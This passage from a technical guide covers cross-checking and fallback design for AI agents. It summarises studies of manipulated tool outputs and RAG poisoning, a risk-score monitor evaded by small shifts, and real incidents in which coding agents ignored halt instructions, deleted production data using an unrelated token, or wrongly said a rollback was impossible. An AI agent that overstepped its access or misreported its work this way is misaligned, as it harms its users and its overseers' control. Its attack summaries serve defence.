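Counting joint errors is a poor test of independence for very reliable sources, because joint errors are so rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Even in an ordinary business, where each source might be wrong once in 1,000 cases, two independent sources would both be wrong about once in a million, so the company would have to check several million records to confirm independence. It could detect strong dependence with far fewer. If a tenth of each source's errors were shared, 50,000 records would contain about five joint errors, whereas independent sources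 would probably produce none.

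## Cross-checking in agents that search, retrieve and compute

Two sources that fail independently help only if the agent compares them before it acts. It can't check every fact this way, because a single request may produce hundreds of tool outputs. The company therefore has to decide which facts the agent should check and what happens when two sources disagree.

### A procedure for cross-checking

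For a $4,000 payment in the invoice example, cross-checking takes five steps:

1. Pick the claims on which the action depends. The payment depends on the amount, on the supplier having delivered the goods, and on the account belonging to the supplier. It does not depend on the supplier's postal address, so an error there can wait.
2. Trace each claim to its origin. The agent read the account number in the database, but the database got it from last night's synchronisation job. The job is the origin.
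3. Get evidence by a route that does not share that origin. A call to the supplier, on the telephone number in the signed contract, bypasses the job, but a second database query does not.
4. Compare the two. The caller should ask the supplier to read out its account number. If the caller reads out the number from the database and asks whether it is right, a busy clerk may just say yes.
5. Decide what a conflict means, preferably before one occurs. A single conflict should hold that payment until someone finds the cause, while a run of them points to the database.

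The telephone number has to come from the contract. Whatever changed the account number in the database could have changed the telephone number there too, and a forged invoice would list the forger's own number.

Tao and Yin separate three properties that people tend to conflate when they call a check independent: it avoids copying the suspect output, it involves a new action that produces evidence, and it draws on a different upstream source. A second database query has the first two properties but draws on the same upstream source, whereas the telephone call draws on a different one.

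If the agent handles 50 invoices an hour and each call takes five minutes, calling about every payment would take more than four hours of staff time for every hour the agent works. If the company calls only when an account number differs from the last one it confirmed, and 50 suppliers change banks in a year, it would make about one call a week. It would also need to call each new supplier once, because there is no earlier number to compare.

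### Whether a second look helps

An agent can do some of this checking itself if it has access to the data behind a tool output. Tao and Yin built a benchmark, ToxicBench, to test whether agents do this and whether it helps. Each task is a question about one or more small tables, mostly with fewer than ten rows. A program alters what the tools return, for example by multiplying an average, attaching a figure to the wrong store or supplying an out-of-date column definition. The tables stay correct, so an agent can still find the right answer by going back to the rows.

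The researchers ran 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks, which are software packages that run a model and its tools in a loop. With correct tool outputs, the agents succeeded on 92–99% of tasks. With altered outputs, success fell by 32 percentage points in LangGraph, 39 in smolagents and 26 in AutoGen. These drops probably understate the harm from a false output, because the agent never received one in 14–26% of the runs.

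In a comparison of nine combinations of model and framework, agents looked for fresh evidence in about 21% of runs after receiving a wrong total or a swapped label, and in 67% after receiving out-of-date metadata. They may have gone back to the rows more often with metadata because they still had to apply a column definition to the data, whereas a total looks like a finished answer.

Tao and Yin then compared four ways of running an agent on the same tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. One was a single attempt. The other three ran the agent twice and used the second answer:

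- Plain retry. The second attempt starts from the original question and does not see the first answer.
- Verification. The second attempt receives the first answer as an untrusted claim, with an instruction to check it against the source data.
- Verification with a checklist. Both attempts also receive a list of things to check, such as units, filters and column meanings.

| Method | Correct, scored by a program (118 tasks) | Correct, judged by people (20 tasks) | Average time |
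|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 89% | 80% | 16.9 s |
| Plain retry | 100% | 100% | 35.9 s |
| Verification | 90% | 100% | 33.6 s |
| Verification with a checklist | 97% | 95% | 39.8 s |

The plain retry did at least as well as either form of verification. The program's scores show almost no benefit from the simple instruction to verify, but they are probably too low. On the 20 tasks that people also judged, the program gave verification only 80% because it failed to recognise some correct answers. The safer conclusion is that a second attempt helped, and that telling the agent to verify added nothing measurable.

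The test's design may explain this. The program altered only the first suitable output across both attempts, so the second attempt usually received correct data whether or not its prompt mentioned checking. A temporary fault in a real tool would behave in much the same way, but with the faulty synchronisation, the database would return the same wrong account number all day.

In a smaller test, the researchers allowed the program to alter one output in each attempt. Success fell by 6 percentage points for both the plain retry and verification, and by 19 for verification with a checklist. With only 16 tasks, these falls could be due to chance. A single attempt had already solved all 16 tasks, so the test could not confirm that a second attempt helps.

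A second attempt roughly doubled the time, adding about 19 seconds. The payment agent handles one invoice every 72 seconds, so it had time for this. Other agents may not, for example if a customer is waiting on the phone.

### When the second look returns the same false value

Tao and Yin also ran a more controlled experiment, in which they set the result of the second look. It used 24 questions about three public tables, covering penguins, cars and bicycle hire. The agent, again Claude Haiku 4.5, received the result of a calculation as a number and two pieces of text that repeated it. The prompt warned that tool outputs might be inaccurate.

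When the results it received were correct, the agent got all 24 questions right on the first attempt. When the researchers falsified the number but left the text alone, it got 20 right. When they falsified all three forms, it got none right. A test that leaves a correct copy of the answer in view can therefore make an agent look much more resistant to false results than it is.

In the second stage, the researchers ran two kinds of follow-up on the 24 failed attempts, twice per question. A retry started over from the question alone, and a review continued from the full record of the failed attempt. Each follow-up received a new result for the same calculation, either entirely correct or entirely false.

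| Follow-up | New result correct | New result false |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Review | 47 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

Only one review with correct evidence failed, because the agent reached the step limit. With false evidence, the agent repeated the false value in 94 of the 96 answers and got the other two wrong by applying a conversion twice.

The source rows and all other calculations were still correct. An agent that doubted an average could have asked for the sum and the count and divided them. In the 96 follow-ups with false evidence, no agent did this or anything similar. The agents may have taken the matching second result as confirmation. Each agent had only six model requests and was told which calculation to repeat, so the experiment does not show what agents would do with more freedom. Still, the result is a reason to specify in advance how an agent should check a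 figure. For example, the instruction "recalculate this average from the rows" rules out repeating the same query, which "check this figure" allows.

In a larger set of 1,572 runs, the program could alter outputs repeatedly. Tao and Yin's scoring program found 101 runs in which the agent gathered fresh evidence and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check the agent made also returned false data.

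ToxicBench's successful checks all went back to the same tables, so none would have caught a mistake in the tables themselves. The invoice example has the same problem because the wrong account number is in the source.

*FinVeriQA* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about company finances. When several agents shared one wrong number, a check against their shared evidence caught 35% of the errors, and a check against an independent source caught 77%. For a reasoning model, the figures were 68% and 90%. The paper calls this an upper-bound study, and a real second source would make mistakes of its own.

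### Finding a conflict and acting on it

A check also has to change what the agent does. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that give financial advice. At each step, the agent recommends three to five stocks from a list of ten, using headlines and each stock's risk score, from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative). The researchers replayed 23-step conversations for ten users, once with correct tool outputs and once with outputs that made risky stocks look safe.

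Across seven models, 65–93% of the turns with false data included a stock too risky for the user. The rate was already 46–78% with correct data, partly because the list was so short, so most of that figure isn't due to the tampering. But the mismatches became more severe in every model. A standard measure of recommendation quality hardly changed (from 0.744 to 0.723 for Claude Sonnet 4.6), so a company that watched only this measure could easily have missed the problem.

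*Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the same paper, reports that a self-verification prompt failed because the agent read the same manipulated data when it checked. Comparing the data with the model's own knowledge detected the tampering much better. With one leading model, this comparison flagged it in 99–100% of turns. But the recommendations were no more suitable overall, because the agent kept using data it had identified as false.

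That agent had completed step 4 of the procedure, but step 5 was missing or had no effect. The company running the agent could put the rule in ordinary code that withholds any recommendation based on a risk score until a conflict over that score is resolved. The paper recommends testing suitability against a data source the agent cannot influence.

The comparison also needs a tolerance. Wu and colleagues tested a monitor that raised an alarm when a stock's risk score differed from a reference score by more than one point. It detected the full attack every time. But when they shifted scores by no more than one point and left the headlines unchanged, the monitor raised no alarm, and the recommendations still changed 61% as much as in the full attack. The monitor also missed attacks that used only false headlines, because these changed no scores.

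A tolerance of zero would catch the small shifts, but it would also raise an alarm whenever a genuine score changed before the reference did. Account numbers are easier to check because any difference matters. If the reference score is current and trustworthy, the company could skip the comparison and give it to the agent directly. Comparing the two makes more sense when the reference is slower or less complete than the live data.

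### False documents in a search

Many systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and placing the best matches in the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The collection may be a company's own files or the whole web, and the person asking usually cannot control what other people put in it.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) showed that an attacker can make a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question by adding a few documents to the collection it searches. The attacker writes these documents so that the search will return them and the model will repeat the false answer. With five such documents per question, the attack succeeded 90% of the time in a collection of millions. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model receives only the few documents that the search returns. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented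 Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one document per question and reported better results than earlier attacks.

A system can retrieve false documents even when no attacker has targeted it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Google's AI search summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable material on a web page.

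In an ordinary RAG system, the model reads all the documents together, so one false document can affect how it treats the rest. It might claim, for instance, that every earlier report is out of date. Xiang and colleagues' defence, RobustRAG, keeps the documents apart:

1. Retrieve a number of passages, ten in the main tests, and divide them into groups. By default, each group holds one passage.
2. Ask the model the question separately for each group. It answers "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
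3. Combine the answers. For a multiple-choice question, a program counts votes. For a short written answer, it extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards the rare ones.
4. For a written answer, ask the model the question once more, giving it only the remaining keywords and none of the passages.

A keyword survives if its count reaches

threshold = min(*α* × *n*, *β*)

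where *n* is the number of groups that gave an answer. The researchers used *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 3 for short answers, so with ten answers the threshold is min(2, 3) = 2. A false name that appears in only one answer has a count of 1, and the program drops it. Two false passages could get the same name through. Higher thresholds would stop them but would also remove more true keywords.

For longer texts, a second version of RobustRAG combines the model's predictions one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token when given each passage separately. No probability can exceed 1, so a single false passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

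### A worked vote and its guarantee

Suppose a traveller's assistant retrieves ten pages to find out which terminal an airline uses, and one is a fake planted by an attacker. Of the nine genuine pages, six list Terminal 2, two list Terminal 3 and one doesn't give a terminal. The attacker's best option is to make the fake page list Terminal 3, but Terminal 2 still wins by six votes to three.

In general, if *k*′ is the number of false pages, the attacker cannot change the result when

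votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > *k*′

with both counts taken from the genuine pages only. Here the lead is 6 − 2 = 4, which is more than 1. Now suppose the attacker gets three false pages into the top ten and pushes out two more genuine ones, a page for Terminal 2 and the page with no answer. The genuine votes are then five to two. Three false votes bring the count to five each, and the guarantee no longer holds.

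A deployed assistant cannot tell which pages are genuine, but it can apply a similar rule to the votes it sees. If the winning answer leads by more than *k*′ votes, it would still lead after losing *k*′ votes, so the genuine pages among the results must favour it.

Xiang and colleagues calculated how often RobustRAG is certain to be right whatever one false passage out of ten contains. They call this certifiable accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, it was 71% with the model Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama-2-7B. For short written answers, it ranged from 26% to 38% across both models and two sets of questions. Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case, as these results for Mistral-7B on 100 questions about recent news show:

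| Measure | Ordinary RAG | RobustRAG with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no false passage | 69% | 71% |
| Accuracy under a PoisonedRAG attack | 16% | 72% |
| Share of attacks that produced the planted answer | 80% | 15% |
| Certifiable accuracy | None | 38% |

When there was no attack, the keyword method did not lower accuracy here, but the token-by-token version lowered it from 69% to 62%. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but weakened the guarantee, because ten passages then make only four groups and a single false passage affects a quarter of them. The loss was larger for long answers. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, the keyword method lowered its quality score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, depending on the task and method.

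The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more than *k*′ of the retrieved passages, and someone has to choose *k*′ without being able to observe how many the attacker controls. Xiang and colleagues argue that a small value is realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. That seems reasonable for web search but less so for a company's shared folder, where anyone with permission to add one file can probably add five. RobustRAG handles an attacker limited to one document best, but it would guarantee nothing if all five documents from a PoisonedRAG attack reached the top ten, because its certifiable accuracy falls to zero when half the passages are false.

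There must also be enough genuine passages that each give the answer on their own. RobustRAG was not designed for questions that require combining facts from several documents, such as whether one supplier's price in March was lower than another's in June. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones but did not test this.

The three models tested are now old, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the voting rule does not depend on the model.

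### Ten pages with one origin

RobustRAG counts passages, but a passage can be wrong even if no one has tampered with it. Suppose the airline moved to Terminal 3 last month. The assistant finds ten pages, and eight are from travel sites that copied the airport's old listing, which says Terminal 2. The airline's page and a recent passenger post say Terminal 3. Terminal 2 wins by eight votes to two, a lead that seems large enough to withstand five false pages.

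All eight votes depend on one listing. If it is wrong, all eight are wrong, so *k*′ is 8 from a single error. In the formula for effective votes, perfect copies have a correlation of 1, so any number of them counts as one vote. Counting one vote per origin gives Terminal 3 a two-to-one win.

An agent could apply this by grouping pages by origin before it votes. RobustRAG already groups passages, but it groups neighbours in the search results, regardless of source. Grouping by origin would be a natural change, though its value would depend on how well the agent can recognise copies.

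Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers, because accurate sources agree too. If eight pages misspell a street name in the same way, or give the same wrong opening date for the terminal, they probably have a common source. Links, credits and publication dates can also reveal copying. None of these signs is reliable against an attacker, who can use a language model to write the same false claim in eight different styles. The agent can then ask where each site could have got the information. If a travel site doesn't say where its terminal information came from, the agent has little reason to count it as an independent source.

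If an agent groups pages too readily, it throws away real confirmation. Two newspapers may each have telephoned the airport and printed nearly identical sentences. Not knowing whether they did hardly matters for a minor question. When a mistake would have serious consequences, it is usually better to check with whoever decides the fact, in this case the airline or the airport, than to keep counting pages.

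A payment agent might find ten old invoices from a supplier, all with the same account number, and treat them as ten confirmations. But if the supplier's billing program printed the number from one stored field each time, the invoices amount to one source. If the supplier has since closed that account, all ten are out of date.

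## Fallback modes: what a system does when a signal cannot be trusted

Cross-checking can leave the payment agent with two account numbers for one supplier and no way to tell which is right. The agent then needs a fallback, which can be as simple as holding the payment until someone phones the supplier.

### The four parts of a fallback

A fallback consists of a trigger, a switch, a reduced behaviour and a return to normal. Each part can fail while the others work. To prepare for a night like the one with the faulty synchronisation, the company might set them up as follows:

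| Part | In the invoice example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than three account numbers change within an hour | The fault doesn't affect what the trigger measures, or harmless events set it off |
| Switch | The software stops reading account numbers from the database | Payments already in the queue still go out |
| Reduced behaviour | The agent pays from a stored list of confirmed numbers and holds everything else | The list is out of date, or held payments pile up faster than staff can clear them |
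| Return to normal | The database gives the right answer for 20 suppliers whose details staff have just confirmed | The system returns while the fault persists, or nobody remembers to switch it back |

Switching back from a fallback is easy to get wrong when a fault comes and goes, as Cloudflare's did. A system that returned to normal after one good file would soon have failed again. Waiting for several good results makes another failure less likely but keeps the fallback running longer.

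### When falling back is worth the cost

Falling back costs something even when the signal turns out to be true. Let *p* be the probability that the signal is false, *L* the loss from acting on a false signal, and *c* the cost of falling back. Acting has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, while falling back costs *c* either way. The agent should therefore fall back when

*p* > *c* ÷ *L*

If holding an invoice and phoning the supplier costs $20, and a payment to the wrong account loses $4,000, the threshold is 20 ÷ 4,000 = 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

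A rough probability is enough to use this rule. Suppose 50 suppliers really change banks in a year, and one other change is false. A changed number then has a 1 in 51 chance of being false, or about 2%. This is four times the threshold, so the agent should hold the payment. Checking all 51 changes costs $1,020 and prevents a loss of $4,000. If an unchanged number is false only once in 10,000 payments, the expected loss from paying is 40 cents, so a $20 phone call isn't worth making.

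The threshold depends on how much money is at risk. For a $40,000 invoice, it is 0.05%. If the company recovers 40% of the money it misdirects, the loss on an average invoice is $2,400 and the threshold rises to 0.83%. The cost of falling back can also rise over time, because suppliers may stop delivering after weeks of late payments, whereas a single late payment is a nuisance.

The rule also assumes that the fallback removes the risk. If the fallback leads to the same loss with probability *b*, the agent should switch only when *p* − *b* > *c* ÷ *L*.

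### Last known good values

A system can fall back on the last value that it had good reason to believe. For the supplier database, this takes four steps:

1. When somebody confirms an account number, store it with the date, in a place the synchronisation job cannot write to.
2. When the trigger fires, read the stored number and ignore the live one.
3. If the stored number is older than a set limit, hold the payment.
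4. Record which payments relied on stored numbers, so that staff can review them later.

The threshold helps to set the limit. If 50 of the company's 2,000 suppliers change banks in a year, a stored account number has about a 2.5% chance of going out of date over a year, or 0.5% over 73 days. After 73 days, holding the payment costs less than trusting the stored number. The limit could reasonably be longer, since banks often return payments sent to closed accounts.

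This fallback suits a fault that changes many records at once, but it is a poor response to a single changed number. On the figures above, 50 of 51 such changes are genuine, so the stored number is almost certainly wrong.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a related method for the credentials that let programs on its rented servers use other AWS services. According to its *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, AWS sends these credentials to every server in advance, and they remain valid for many hours. If the delivery system breaks, the programs keep working with the credentials they already have. The expiry time also limits how long a stolen credential is useful.

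### Alternative tools

A system can also get the same fact from a different tool. *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, part of AWS's guidance for AI agents, recommends planning a chain of alternatives for critical tools. An agent goes from the main tool to a second one, then to reduced functionality, and finally to a person. AWS advises keeping the order in a shared registry of tools, so that updating it doesn't require changing each agent's code.

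This fallback chain is one provider's recommendation, and it starts only after an error or timeout. It would not start if a database promptly returned wrong account numbers. The second tool also has to be independent of the first, as the backup databases in the 2023 US flight stoppage apparently were not.

*Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the AWS engineer Jacob Gabrielson, is much less favourable to this kind of design. Gabrielson writes that Amazon almost never uses fallbacks for critical failures in its services. He describes an outage from around 2001, when Amazon's retail site began showing shipping speeds beside its products. The web servers got the speeds from caches (stores of recent answers) because the database could not handle so many queries. If a cache failed, its server queried the database directly.

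The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every server queried the database instead. The database locked up, which took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses worldwide depended on the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, the cache failure would only have prevented customers from seeing shipping speeds.

Gabrielson objects to fallbacks mainly because they run rarely, so their bugs can stay hidden for years and then appear during an emergency. He prefers to make the main system more reliable or to run both routes all the time. His advice probably applies less well to an agent that depends on another company's tool, because the agent's owner cannot make that tool more reliable. But running both routes all the time has a benefit he doesn't discuss. The company can compare the two answers for every payment, which helps it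 detect false data.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that sits between a program and a service and stops calls to the service after repeated failures. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, explains that it saves the program from waiting for calls that will probably fail and takes load off a struggling service. The terms come from electrical circuit breakers, so "closed" means that calls go through and "open" means that they don't. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states:

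1. Closed. Calls reach the service, and the breaker counts recent failures. If the count exceeds a limit within a set period, the breaker opens.
2. Open. The breaker rejects every call at once, or returns a default or stored answer, while a timer runs.
3. Half-open. When the timer runs out, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. If they succeed, it closes. If any of them fails, it opens again and restarts the timer.

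AWS's guidance for agents calls circuit breakers, which cut off calls to a failing dependency, the single most effective control against cascading failures and recommends them for every external dependency. Its example settings cut off calls when 50% of calls in 60 seconds return errors, or after five timeouts in a row, and allow trial calls after 30 seconds.

A breaker with those settings would have stayed closed throughout the invoice example, since the database answered every query. The company could make it count suspicious values as well as errors. A breaker set to open on the fourth changed account number in an hour would open within about five minutes of the agent starting work. The trial calls would also need to change, because a prompt answer doesn't prove that the data is correct. The breaker should look up account numbers that staff have just confirmed and check that the results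 match.

Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, points out that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. Large databases often store records in separate parts, for example with names from A to H on one machine. If only that machine fails, a single breaker for the database must either block everyone or let the failing calls continue. A separate breaker for each part would solve this, but Brooker notes that the calling program usually doesn't have information about how the database is divided, and mostly shouldn't.

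Microsoft warns that a breaker can keep switching back and forth if it starts its trial calls too soon, and that if it waits too long, it rejects calls after the service has recovered. Microsoft suggests letting an administrator open or close the breaker by hand. It also describes saving rejected requests and resending them later. Before resending a payment, the software should look up the account number again, because the saved request may contain the false one.

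### Read-only and propose-only operation

An agent can also keep working with fewer powers. In read-only mode it can look things up but change nothing. In propose-only mode it can prepare a change, but a person has to release it. The payment agent could go on matching invoices to deliveries and drafting payments, which would save staff much of the work. The drafts would still contain the wrong account numbers, so this fallback depends on reviewers catching them.

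Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, has its own agent hold destructive operations until the user reviews them, as Abdelwahab explains in a post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

The limits need to be set in the agent's permissions, where the agent cannot ignore them. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes a failure in Cursor, an AI coding tool whose "Plan Mode" is meant to keep agents read-only until the user approves a plan. Crane reports that in December 2025, after an agent deleted files and shut down running programs despite explicit instructions to halt, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. If the payment agent's credentials allow it only to create drafts, a similar bug in its software could not release money.

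### The Simplex design

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a more ambitious fallback. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, summarises the design as switching between a high-performance system and a high-assurance one. The aim is to use the high-performance system most of the time while keeping the safety of the simpler one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They can use both safely:

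1. Run the fast program, but let it only rearrange the items, so that it can't add, delete or alter any.
2. Check that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list.
3. If the result is in order and arrived on time, use it.
4. Otherwise, sort the list with the slow program.

The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is. This works because a sorted list is easy to recognise, but a machine often can't check whether a steering or braking command is the right one. Sha's design instead checks something easier, which is whether the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety after the command is carried out. If it could, the complex controller stays in charge. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

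A warehouse robot shows how this works. Suppose its top speed is 2 metres per second, it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and a monitor checks its position every 0.1 seconds. The robot needs at most

2 × 0.1 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1.2 metres

to travel until the next check and then stop. As long as the nearest obstacle is further away than that, a complex AI model can steer. At 1.2 metres, the monitor switches to a simple program that brakes.

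Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its second controller uses rules from the 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the second one can handle. Fallback controllers can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground, as a preset roll and pull.

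The idea suits AI because nobody can verify a large model the way engineers verify a short program. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to machines controlled by large AI models, and notes that the safe controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, not match everything the model can do. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, observe that in the traditional design the simple controller stays in charge forever once it has taken over. Their version can switch back, and it retrains the AI controller after a mistake.

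Simplex protects against bad decisions much better than against false data. If a dirty sensor reports that a shelf is 3 metres away when it is 1 metre away, the monitor leaves the complex model in charge, and the simple program would have misjudged the distance too. Engineers can allow for a small error by switching earlier. If the sensor can overstate the distance by up to 0.3 metres, the monitor should switch to the simple program at a reading of 1.5 metres, when the shelf is still at least 1.2 metres away. Larger errors require a second sensor.

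The payment agent has the same problem, but worse, because an account number leaves no margin for error. A simple program that pays only confirmed account numbers could take over from the agent, but the monitor would still need an independent record to determine when to switch.

### Stopping a driverless car

A driverless taxi has no one to take over when it cannot safely continue its trip, so it has to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping where a crash is unlikely. A quiet kerb is better than a traffic lane, but the car may not be able to reach the kerb.

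On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. As a fallback, Waymo's robotaxis treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day. But a car sometimes requests a remote employee's confirmation before it moves. During the power cut, many cars sent requests at about the same time, creating a backlog, and some waited so long that they added to the congestion.

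Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks and that stopped robotaxis blocked traffic. It raises the possibility that hundreds of frozen cars could become obstacles during an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford CIS notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so clearing them might have required moving particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately may struggle to do that.

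Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then returned the cars to their depots in waves. The company later began an update to give its cars more information about regional power cuts.

Like Amazon's caches, the cars had a fallback that worked when one of them needed it and failed when many did. The payment agent could have the same problem. One phone call a week is easy to fit in, but after the faulty synchronisation, each hour of the agent's work would create four hours of calls. Its fallback should include a plan for that many calls, such as paying from stored numbers and phoning only about the largest invoices.

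### Choosing between fail-open and fail-closed

The threshold also helps determine what the agent should do when a check can't be completed. If nobody at the supplier answers the phone, the company has learned nothing, so the probability of a false number is the same as before the call.

Suppose the call was about a changed account number. The chance that the number is false is still about 2%, above the 0.5% threshold, so the agent should fail closed and hold the payment. If the call was a routine check on an unchanged number, the chance is about 0.01%. The agent should then fail open and pay, because the harm from making the supplier wait would outweigh the risk. Fowler draws a similar contrast between card authorisations, which a shop can queue for later, and page data, which may be fine to show slightly out of date when the shop can't get fresh data.

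The right choice can change while the agent waits. If a supplier is about to stop deliveries, which would cost the company $500, the threshold rises to 12.5%, and paying a changed number at 2% risk becomes the cheaper option. A fraudster can exploit this by posing as an angry supplier who demands immediate payment, so 2% is no longer a good estimate once someone starts applying pressure.

### Fallbacks that an attacker triggers

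An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car stopped, as it should when something unexpected blocks its view or path, and stayed there until somebody removed the cone. In the invoice example, anyone able to edit four supplier records could open the circuit breaker and interrupt payments to all 2,000 suppliers.

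The attacker may also prefer the fallback because it is weaker. In 2014, Google researchers described POODLE, an attack on encrypted connections between browsers and websites. When a connection failed, many browsers retried with an older encryption protocol. An attacker on the same network could make the newer protocols fail until the browser fell back to the 18-year-old SSL 3.0, then exploit a flaw in it to steal login cookies. Browser makers responded by removing SSL 3.0.

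For each fallback, a company can ask what an attacker would gain by triggering it. If the payment agent fell back on the account number printed on the invoice, a fraudster could disrupt the database and then send a forged invoice. Holding the payment gives the fraudster much less, though a saboteur could still use it to cause delays. The company can reduce those delays by holding only the affected suppliers' payments.

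### Limiting the damage when no check fires

Sometimes a false signal passes every check, and the agent acts on it instead of falling back. The amount of damage then depends on limits that apply whether or not anyone suspects a fault.

A cap limits how much the agent can do in a given period, but it has to measure something that the fault changes. The agent normally pays $1.6 million a day, so a cap on total payments would have to be higher than that. The faulty synchronisation changed the recipients but not the amounts, so the agent would never reach that cap. A better cap would limit payments to accounts that the supplier has never used before. Only about one established supplier a week changes banks, so $20,000 a day would probably be enough unless the company takes on many new suppliers. On the morning after the fault, the agent would reach this cap after five payments, or about six minutes,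 which would give somebody a reason to look at the database.

A delay gives people time to find an error before it becomes permanent. If payments wait two working days (16 working hours) before they leave the company's bank, and someone finds a fault after six hours, the company loses no money and only has to cancel the payments. If the fault takes 40 working hours to find, the payments from the first 24 have gone, and the exposure is $4.8 million instead of the $8 million it would be without the delay. The delay is more useful if the company tells each supplier where it is about to send the money.

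Staged rollout limits how far a change spreads at first. The synchronisation job could update 20 of the 2,000 suppliers and wait a day before it updates the rest. Those 20 would account for about four payments, or $16,000. However, a day without complaints would be little evidence that the payments had arrived, because a supplier may not notice a missing payment for a week. Somebody would have to ask the suppliers whether they received the money.

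Rollback means restoring an earlier state. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends techniques from databases, such as logging every operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data and storing read-only backups. It also notes that some actions can't be undone. In the invoice example, restoring the old account numbers doesn't bring back the money, but staff could use the log to find which payments to try to recall.

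Vanlightly doubts that an agent should repair its own mistakes, because the misunderstanding that caused the damage may also spoil the repair. In one of his cases, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked and destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo the move, the agent looked for the files in a folder that had never existed. In another case, Replit's coding agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

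### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's production database. This was the agent's own mistake and not the result of poisoned data, but the case is useful because every safeguard that could have limited the damage was missing or seemed to be.

Crane, who founded PocketOS, says the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's data. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token from a file unrelated to the agent's task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also gave permission to delete volumes.

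Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is not very reliable, but this one fits the events. The agent treated an assumption about the volume as fact, and nothing checked it.

Railway had a delay that would have helped, but it applied only to volumes deleted through the website, the route that people mostly used. Those volumes stayed recoverable for 48 hours. Railway's API, the interface that programs use and the route an agent was more likely to take, deleted volumes at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this limit to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April.

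The backups appeared to be gone too. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. His customers spent the Saturday serving people whose bookings they could no longer see. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports. Crane also says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but the website didn't make the choice obvious. Both companies have reasons to blame the other, but they agree that one token could delete the data and cut off at least the ordinary access to its backups.

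A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot delete it, and an agent may be able to use any credential it can find. PocketOS never gave its agent the token for its task. A company that wants to know what its agent can destroy should search the machine the agent runs on for passwords and tokens and check what each of them permits. The safest backup is probably in a separate account, with credentials kept off that machine and a setting that prevents anyone from deleting the backup for a fixed period.

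Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab describes the principle as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

### What the EU AI Act requires

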